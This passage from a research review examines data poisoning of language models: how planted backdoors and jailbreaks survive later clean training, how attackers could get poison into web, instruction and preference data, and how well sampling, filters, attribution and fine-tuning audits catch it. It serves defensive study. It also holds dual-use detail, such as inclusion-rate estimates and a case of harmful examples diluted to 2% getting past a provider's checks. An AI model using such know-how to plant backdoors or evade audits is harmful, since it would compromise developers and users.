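The failure with 250 documents is also weaker evidence about the number 250 than it seems, because the documents were short. At 200 tokens each, they held about 50,000 tokens in total, roughly an eighth of the text in the 250 documents that planted gibberish. The 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the gibberish poison.

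### What clean training erodes

Clean instruction tuning brought out the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted in pretraining, but it greatly weakened a similar one planted by fine-tuning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuned coding models on 2,345 examples with the trigger, each paired with a clean version, until the trigger worked every time. The attacker here supplies the whole model, so 2,345 does not measure how many examples a data poisoning attack needs, but the experiment still helps show how later training weakens a backdoor.

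| Parameters | Before clean training | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The figures come from one try on each of 100 prompts, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. Almost all the drop in the attack's success rate happened during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks left what remained of the backdoor in place, as it mostly did in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. Without the trigger in its training prompts, a model rarely or never writes the attacker's command, so reinforcement learning has little or nothing to penalise. Supervised fine-tuning contained no triggers either, but it ran for 3,000 updates, compared with 150 steps for reinforcement learning, and may have changed the model more.

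*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports even greater losses. Clean-up fine-tuning completely removed a simple backdoor from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and left less than 5% of its effect in a Llama model with 1 billion. A backdoor installed by another method kept up to 91% of its effect in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in the one with 1.5 billion. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors survive better in larger models, and Hu and colleagues found the same for pretraining poison, so the effect of size seems to depend on how the attacker installs the backdoor.

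Clean pretraining erodes a backdoor more slowly. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The ASR fell slowly from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison with clean text, but they tested too few mixtures to find a pattern.

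A separate run had five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, followed by clean text for the rest of the schedule, about 995 batches. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so it dropped about as much between 10 and 100 batches as between 100 and 1,000. If this continued for the 150 billion tokens or more that follow Olmo 3's main pretraining stage (about 71,500 batches of this size), the total drop would be only about 1.6 times the drop after 995 batches. That is a long extrapolation from one short run, and those later stages use different data.

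Training on the clean text also made the backdoor more precise, since Pythia soon stopped switching to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. A backdoor learned early in pretraining may therefore be weaker by the end but harder to notice by accident.

Examples that oppose the planted behaviour weaken a backdoor much faster. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned the language switch from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, and fine-tuned them on questions in German with answers in English. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor. With at least 100, the ASR was below 30%, though it never reached zero. Removing most of the backdoor took about as many examples as installing it. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the ASR close to zero, with or without ordinary instruction tuning beforehand.

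The developer in this test has to know which behaviour to correct, but not the trigger. This is easy for a jailbreak, because ordinary safety training already pairs harmful requests with refusals. It is much harder for a behaviour nobody expects, such as a specific command. This probably helps explain why safety training removed the jailbreak of Zhang and colleagues, while DPO on safety data had almost no effect on the agent backdoor.

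### Poison placed first or last

Souly and colleagues also changed where the poison appeared within a single fine-tuning run. In one version of the Llama jailbreak experiment, they put all the poisoned examples and their matching refusals before the harmless instructions instead of scattering them at random.

Clean data weakened the attack much more when it came after the poison than when it was mixed in. Mixing in 100,000 clean examples raised the number of poisoned examples needed only from about 30 to 34. When the clean data came afterwards, the ASR fell almost to zero by 100,000 examples, however many poisoned examples Llama had seen. The clean data contained no refusals, so it did not directly train the model against the backdoor. It still removed the backdoor, but this took about a thousand times as many examples as the corrective training of GPT-3.5-turbo.

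In a single shuffled dataset, some poisoned examples arrive near the end and restore the effect that clean examples have weakened. Poison from an earlier stage is not restored this way, because all of it comes before the next stage's data. So even if the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays constant within one stage, that number may not be enough for the attack to survive the next.

Bordt and Pawelczyk found signs of the same forgetting in pretraining, using harmless data. They added a faint artificial signal to some of the training text, and could detect it more reliably in the finished model when that text appeared later in training. They also scattered answers to test questions through the corpus. Four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19. The effect of a few repetitions had mostly faded by the end of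 training, but many repetitions had a lasting effect.

When poison came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, no training followed it, but it had to change a model that had already trained on the clean data. With a constant learning rate, the attack worked well with 100 poisoned examples but not with 20. It needed fewer poisoned examples when the whole set had 1,000 examples than when it had 10,000, so the amount of clean data did matter when the poison came last. Souly and colleagues suspect that harmless fine-tuning moves the model to a state from which the backdoor is harder to learn, but they have no firm explanation. Pythia, by contrast, was no harder to poison after four times as much pretraining.

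The paper's text reports that 20 poisoned examples were enough when placed at the start, but the caption of a related graph describes early poison as mostly ineffective. Because of this inconsistency, the figure of 20 is best left out of any comparison.

### Poison in the instruction data and the preference data

In practice, instruction tuning usually comes before preference training, so a jailbreak planted in the instruction data has to survive a later stage with many examples that train against it. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with the backdoor that had reached an ASR above 90% when they poisoned 90 of 4,500 refusals (2%). Clean PPO brought the ASR close to zero in Llama 3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Clean DPO also brought it close to zero at every model size, but in that comparison the team had poisoned only 0.5% of the refusals (about 22).

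In the smallest Qwen model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals (180 examples) still gave an ASR of 0% after DPO. So 90 examples were enough to install the poisoned behavior, but for it to survive clean DPO in this model would take more than 180, if any number would work. Flipping about 638 randomly chosen pairs in the DPO data itself gave an ASR of 92.8%, though that attack had no later training stage to survive.

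When 0.5% of the refusals in the instruction data and 1% of the preference pairs were poisoned with the same trigger, the attack success rate in the smallest Qwen model was 100%. Poison in the instruction data added nothing unless the preference data was poisoned too, so Sanderson and colleagues' description of the two contributions as additive is misleading.

With PPO, neither attack had much effect alone, even with 5% of the preference pairs (about 2,127) flipped. Combining the same flipped pairs with 90 poisoned refusals produced a strong jailbreak in the larger models. The poisoned instruction data made the assistant write harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then rewarded those answers. A clean reward model would have scored them low, and PPO would have trained them away.

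In Llama, poisoning just 0.5% of the refusals, or about 22 examples, made answers after the trigger clearly more harmful when combined with the poisoned reward model. The smallest Qwen model resisted the combined attack even with 10% of the pairs flipped. Sanderson and colleagues take this to mean that a model needs a certain capacity to retain the backdoor through PPO.

### Why the "1.5% budget" is not one budget

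Sanderson and colleagues argue that an attacker with a fixed budget of 1.5% does better by splitting it between the two stages than by spending it all on one. But they add a percentage of 4,500 refusals to a percentage of a much larger set of preference pairs. If they used all 42,537 pairs that Rando and Tramèr counted in the same part of the Anthropic data, then

1.5% of refusals = 0.015 × 4,500 ≈ 68 examples;

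1.5% of pairs = 0.015 × 42,537 ≈ 638 pairs;

0.5% of refusals + 1% of pairs ≈ 22 + 425 = 447 items.

The largest of these three budgets is more than nine times the smallest. The next table gives the counts for the main comparisons in the smallest Qwen model, all followed by DPO.

| Poisoned refusals | Flipped pairs | Sum of the percentages | Total count | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 4% | 180 | 0% |
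| 90 | 212 | 2.5% | 302 | 60.8% |
| 22 | 425 | 1.5% | 447 | 100% |
| 0 | 638 | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0 | 851 | 2% | 851 | 100% |

The split attack used 30% fewer poisoned items than the attack on DPO alone and did slightly better, which strengthens the case for splitting. Adding 22 poisoned refusals to 425 flipped pairs helped at least as much as adding another 213 flipped pairs. However, the gap between 92.8% and 100% is only 18 of the 250 test prompts, and a second training run might change it.

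The counts weaken another of the paper's comparisons. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a "greater total budget" of 2% of refusals and 0.5% of pairs reached an ASR of only 60.8%, which suggests that the attacker divided it badly. But this budget contained about a third fewer poisoned examples than the one that reached 100%, which may partly explain its lower ASR.

Even a total count doesn't reflect that writing a harmful answer takes more work than swapping a label, or that the attacker needs access to both datasets. For an attacker who can reach only the instruction data, the relevant number is still the 180 examples that failed.

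### Silenced or removed?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training suppresses the backdoor without erasing it, because poison at the later stage can bring it back. The two-stage experiments don't quite establish this, since the preference data in those runs was poisoned from the start. The backdoor never went through a clean stage, so the poisoned pairs may have preserved it rather than revived it.

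In a three-stage experiment that comes closer to a real test, the team poisoned Llama's instruction data, ran clean DPO, and then trained with PPO on a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return, although the same reward-model poison had worked without the clean DPO stage in between. A backdoor planted during DPO persisted through poisoned PPO. Clean DPO therefore either erased the earlier backdoor or weakened it too much for this amount of later poison to revive it.

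Two attackers who use different triggers also get little help from each other. The team poisoned 1% of the refusals in Llama's instruction-tuning data (45 examples) with one trigger and 1% of its DPO preference pairs (about 425) with another. They then scored the model's answers to harmful requests with a clean reward model, which gives more harmful answers lower scores. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the instruction-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Poisoned preference data kept an earlier backdoor strong only when both used the same trigger.

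## Getting poison into a training set, and finding it there

The poison counts in these experiments cover only examples that are already in the training data, where researchers put them directly. A real attacker has to plant the examples somewhere and hope that the developer collects and keeps them. The developer may also look for poison before training. The difficulty of each of these steps could matter more to an attacker than whether a backdoor needs 30 examples or 250.

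### Planted text on the web

Only some of the text an attacker plants on the web will end up in a training set. If the inclusion rate is the share that does, then

documents to plant = documents needed ÷ inclusion rate.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and AI developers train on copies of the site that Wikipedia makes twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, used records of past edits to estimate how often a well-timed false edit would get into the copy. Their conservative estimate for English Wikipedia was 6.5%. For other languages it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

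At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into the copy would take about 3,800 edits. The team made no edits, and they expect bans and editing limits to keep the real rate lower. They suggest that Wikipedia hold each copy back while trusted editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

The share of a corpus that an attacker could poison this way depends on how much of the corpus comes from Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of documents. If an attacker poisoned 6.5% of those, the poisoned documents would make up 0.0044% of the collection, or about 170,000 of its 3.87 billion documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.27% for the older Dolma corpus, which is about 60 times higher.

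Other datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content, so anyone who downloads the content later gets whatever is at those addresses by then. In 13 such datasets, mostly of images, Carlini and colleagues found that 0.09% to 6.5% of the data was at addresses whose registration had lapsed, so a new owner could replace it. They checked two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none. Several datasets have since added checksums, which reveal whether a file has changed. But filtering by checksum also discards files with harmless changes. In one dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched the originals.

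Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, where an outsider can sometimes add a comment. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the inclusion rate for such comments with a method called HALFLIFE. The team simulated the comments on stored copies of web pages and multiplied three measured shares:

- 3.4% of the pages had comments;
- 71.9% of the planted comments were still there after software had extracted the text from the page;
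- 5.5% of the pages with a surviving comment passed the filters used for Dolma 3.

The product is 0.13%, so an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. About 4% of the comments that the attacker manages to post would be included, so 250 documents would take about 6,300 comments.

The filters removed most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments.

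The figure of 190,000 could be too low. In a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, 250 documents would take more than 800,000 attempts. The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words (roughly 50 tokens), while the documents in the gibberish experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match 250 of those documents, which would mean trying more than 6 million pages.

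Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training, and the team tested how this affects four kinds of poison. Claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish in only 1.2%. Harmful answers meant to plant a jailbreak survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger in only 6.7%. If a developer rewrote all its web text, planting 250 gibberish documents through comments would take about 16 million attempts. Rewriting is much less effective against false beliefs, because an attacker can express them in ordinary sentences.

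Online advertisements also put outsiders' text on many websites, but their inclusion rate appears close to zero. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in stored web pages. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, none of the text they could extract from the slots came from an advertiser.

All these figures come from simulations and one set of filters. Companies that don't publish their methods may crawl and filter the web differently, so the inclusion rate for their models could be much higher or lower.

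### Access to later training data

Comparable inclusion rates for instruction, preference and customer data are hard to find. Contractors write some instruction data. Other examples come from users, who may submit their chatbot conversations or use a service that keeps conversations for training.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied how a malicious contributor could use this kind of access to make the finished model reveal questions that other users contributed. They fine-tuned models on 5,040 clean examples plus 50, 100 or 200 poisoned ones. With 50 poisoned examples, one 14-billion-parameter model reproduced 8.84% of the other users' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38% without poison. Changing the size of the fine-tuning set made little difference if the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

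The attack was weaker when the attacker had less control. With 100 poisoned examples, the same model revealed 8.44% of the questions when the attacker wrote both the prompts and the answers, and 3.49% when the attacker wrote only the prompts and a chatbot produced the answers. Hillel and colleagues also found that the attack was weaker when their attacker could vote on answers but not write them.

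These experiments put every poisoned example into the training set, so they assume an inclusion rate of 100%. A service with many users may keep only a small fraction of their conversations for training. If it kept one in five, an attacker would need about 250 conversations to insert 50 poisoned examples. If it kept one in a thousand, the attacker would need about 50,000. Without knowing this rate, we cannot say whether instruction data is easier to poison than the web, even when an attack needs fewer examples in instruction data than in web data.

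The same uncertainty applies to preference data. A service that trains on users' votes lets outsiders influence its data directly, while human raters contribute little to a set like Olmo 3's. Customers who fine-tune a model through a provider choose all the data themselves, so only the provider's checks can stop them from poisoning it. An outsider who wants to poison a customer's model first has to get poisoned examples into that customer's data.

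### What a random sample contains

Suppose k of the N examples in a dataset are poisoned, and a reader checks m examples chosen at random. If m is much smaller than N, the chance that the reader sees at least one poisoned example is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ.

If 250 of the 10,000 examples in a training set are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones. A random sample of 100,000 of those documents would have a 15% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned ones.

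The next table applies the formula to several attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Poisoned | Total | Chance that 100 examples include poison | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in instruction data, Llama | 30 | 1,000 | 95% | About 100 |
| Jailbreak in instruction data, Llama and Qwen | 90 | 24,500 | 31% | About 800 |
| Language switch, GPT-3.5-turbo | 90 | 100,000 | 9% | About 3,300 |
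| Jailbreak through DPO, random pairs | 638 | 42,537 | 78% | About 200 |
| Jailbreak through PPO | 2,127 | 42,537 | 99% | About 60 |
| Gibberish in pretraining | 250 | 155 million | 0.02% | About 1.85 million |

At a minute per document, one person would need about 15 years of full-time work to get through the last sample, but less than two hours for the first attack's sample of 100.

Fine-tuning data loses much of this advantage when the set is large. In a set of 1,000, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain at least one of the 90 poisoned examples that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch language. In the set of 100,000, a sample of that size would contain one only 9% of the time. With 250 poisoned examples in a set as large as Olmo 3 Instruct's, the chance would be about 1%.

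A reader has to check roughly 3 ÷ k of a dataset containing k poisoned examples to have a 95% chance of seeing any of them. That is 1.2% of the dataset for 250 poisoned examples, 3.3% for 90 and 10% for 30. An attack that needs fewer examples is harder to find by sampling, unless the dataset is smaller too. Inspection is easier in fine-tuning only because many fine-tuning sets are small.

### False alarms

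An automatic filter can check every example, but it also flags clean ones. Suppose a filter catches all the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean examples. In the set of 10,000 with 250 poisoned examples, it would flag about 350, including the 250 poisoned ones, and a person could read them all in a day. Among the 155 million pretraining documents, it would flag about 1.55 million, of which about one in 6,200 would be poisoned.

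The developer can instead discard everything the filter flags without reading it. False alarms then matter much less, because deleting 1% of a pretraining corpus does little harm. The share of poison that the filter misses matters most, because it becomes another factor in the inclusion rate. A filter that catches 60% of the poison would force an attacker to get 2.5 times as many documents past the other filters.

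A filter that catches most of the poison in a small fine-tuning set may still not stop an attack. If an attacker has planted 250 examples and needs only 30, the filter has to remove more than 220, or 88%, of them. But a person who recognises one poisoned example can search for others like it or discard everything from the same contributor.

A pretraining developer can also reduce the inclusion rate without identifying any poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests removing readers' comments before extracting a page's text, or being more suspicious of pages that let anyone comment. Removing all comments would stop this attack but would also discard useful ones.

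### Recognising poison in instruction data

The calculations above assume that a reader or filter recognises every poisoned example, but some poisoned examples look ordinary. Fendley and colleagues call an attack "clean label" if a human would judge every poisoned example to be correctly labelled.

Furukawa and Oprea tested four automatic detection methods on a mixture of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. One method, an AI judge that assessed each example's relevance, safety and privacy, found 4.1% of the poisoned examples. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly worse than flagging at random. The other three methods looked for statistically unusual text. The best of them, when it examined only the answers, found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

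Even the best filter would have left about 61 poisoned examples in the data. In several of their tests, 50 worked about as well as 100 or 200, so this filter might not have weakened the attack much.

Sampling also works less well when readers rarely recognise poisoned examples. If a reader recognised only 4.1% of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 from the set of 10,000 would fall from 92% to 10%.

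Detection depends heavily on the kind of poison. Draganov and colleagues first tried their filters on a standard backdoor with an unusual trigger word, and both a simple comparison of word frequencies and an AI judge caught every poisoned example. The same kinds of filter caught less than 6% of the team's own poison, which consisted of short, ordinary answers written by a model with a hidden preference. They flagged a similar share of clean data, so they were hardly detecting the poison.

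Telling the judge how the attack worked and what it promoted barely helped. After this judge filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers, compared with 50% when the team removed a random tenth of the data instead. Having another model reword every answer weakened some attacks but did not reliably stop them.

This poison was hard to recognise, but in the main experiments it made up the entire fine-tuning set. Wan and colleagues' correctly labelled poison was less effective than their mislabelled poison. Attackers may often have to choose between using few examples and using ordinary-looking ones. Furukawa and Oprea's attack, which used 50 examples, is a partial exception, but it only made the model leak more of its training questions. An ordinary-looking jailbreak might need more examples.

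There is very little evidence on how well people recognise poison. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) reports a pilot in which two of six machine-learning PhD students found the one poisoned text among 100, but the test was too small to support any conclusion. Draganov and colleagues thought their poisoned examples looked harmless but did not test this with independent reviewers. Reading 100 examples, which takes two hours, could therefore be worthwhile or almost useless, depending on the attack.

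### Flipped labels in preference data

A reader can't recognise a flipped preference label from the text alone, since both answers may be genuine. The reader has to judge which answer is better and compare that judgement with the label. People often disagree in these judgements, so many suspicious labels are honest mistakes or differences of opinion.

Software can look for labels that conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version of DPO that gives less weight to pairs that seem unreliable. In simulated data with 5% or 10% of labels flipped, the method detected 70% of the flips and wrongly flagged 1.2% of clean pairs when some of the flips involved fairly close choices. When one answer was always clearly better, it detected 98% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean pairs.

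This could make the preference attack that needs the fewest poisoned pairs easier to find. Pathmanathan and colleagues selected the 212 pairs that a clean model ranked most confidently, and these are probably the clear-cut pairs whose flipped labels stand out most. But nobody appears to have run this detector on their poisoned data, and real answers vary in many more ways than simulated ones.

Detection is much harder when the attacker designs pairs to look normal. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which concerns image generators, detectors based on reward scores found at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. Flagging 5% of all pairs at random would have found about 5% of the poisoned ones. The result may not carry over to text, but it shows that a high detection rate for simple label flips doesn't extend to every attack on preference data.

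### Tracing a backdoor to its source

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a test on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of which (5%) were poisoned. Methods based on gradients did poorly, but a method that also used the model's internal representations of the text identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

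That test started from a prompt already known to set off the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompt, so the method is more useful for cleaning up after an attack than for discovering one. It also requires training the model first.

Attribution takes a lot of computation, and *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) notes that this limits its use on larger models. Small fine-tuning sets are also easier to check because they have fewer examples to score. But a high score doesn't guarantee that deleting the example will remove the behaviour. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies have found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting examples.

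### Checking a whole fine-tuning job

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can refuse a whole job without identifying each poisoned example. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent access to the customer's data and to the model before and after fine-tuning, and had it score the risk from 0 to 10. They tested the agent on eight attacks that basic content moderation did not detect and on five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times.

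The next table shows how often the agent correctly identified a harmful job when auditing it, with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of harmless jobs.

| What the agent could do | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| View individual training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| View examples and question both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a summary of all the data | 43.7% | 51.1% |
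| The same, with a summary and tailored safety tests | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, and run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The summary helped because the agent otherwise looked at only some of the data. In one attack, 1% of the examples were harmful, so an agent that viewed ten at random would have had about a 10% chance of seeing one. Other AI models produced the summary by reading the whole dataset in parts.

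Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a single high score could move the threshold for 1% false alarms. This probably explains why adding the tailored tests seems to cut detection at that threshold from 43.7% to 4.2%, even though it raises detection at 5% false alarms. The 5% figures are more reliable, and they suggest that looking at the data alone catches somewhat over two-fifths of these jobs and that testing the model as well raises this to about three-fifths.

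Bowen and colleagues reported on the checks in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on data containing a few harmful answers, OpenAI's system detected the harmful behaviour in the finished models and disabled them. It did not block GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 after the same training. With the politically biased data, it blocked only GPT-4o mini, while GPT-4o and GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on the team's bias scale.

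The team then tested a modified set of harmful examples. OpenAI's system blocked GPT-4o from training on these examples alone, but allowed training when they made up 2% of an otherwise harmless dataset. After this training, the share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 94% to 4%. These tests used models from 2024, and OpenAI may have changed its checks since.

Testing contributions separately can miss poison. Clarke and colleagues showed that examples that do nothing alone can plant a backdoor once clean data is added, so a provider would have to test a model trained on the complete mixture.

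Li and colleagues tested defences that act before, during or after fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. How well a defence worked also depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had already had safety training. They also found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so a provider that inspected every example and correctly found no poison would still need to test the finished model.
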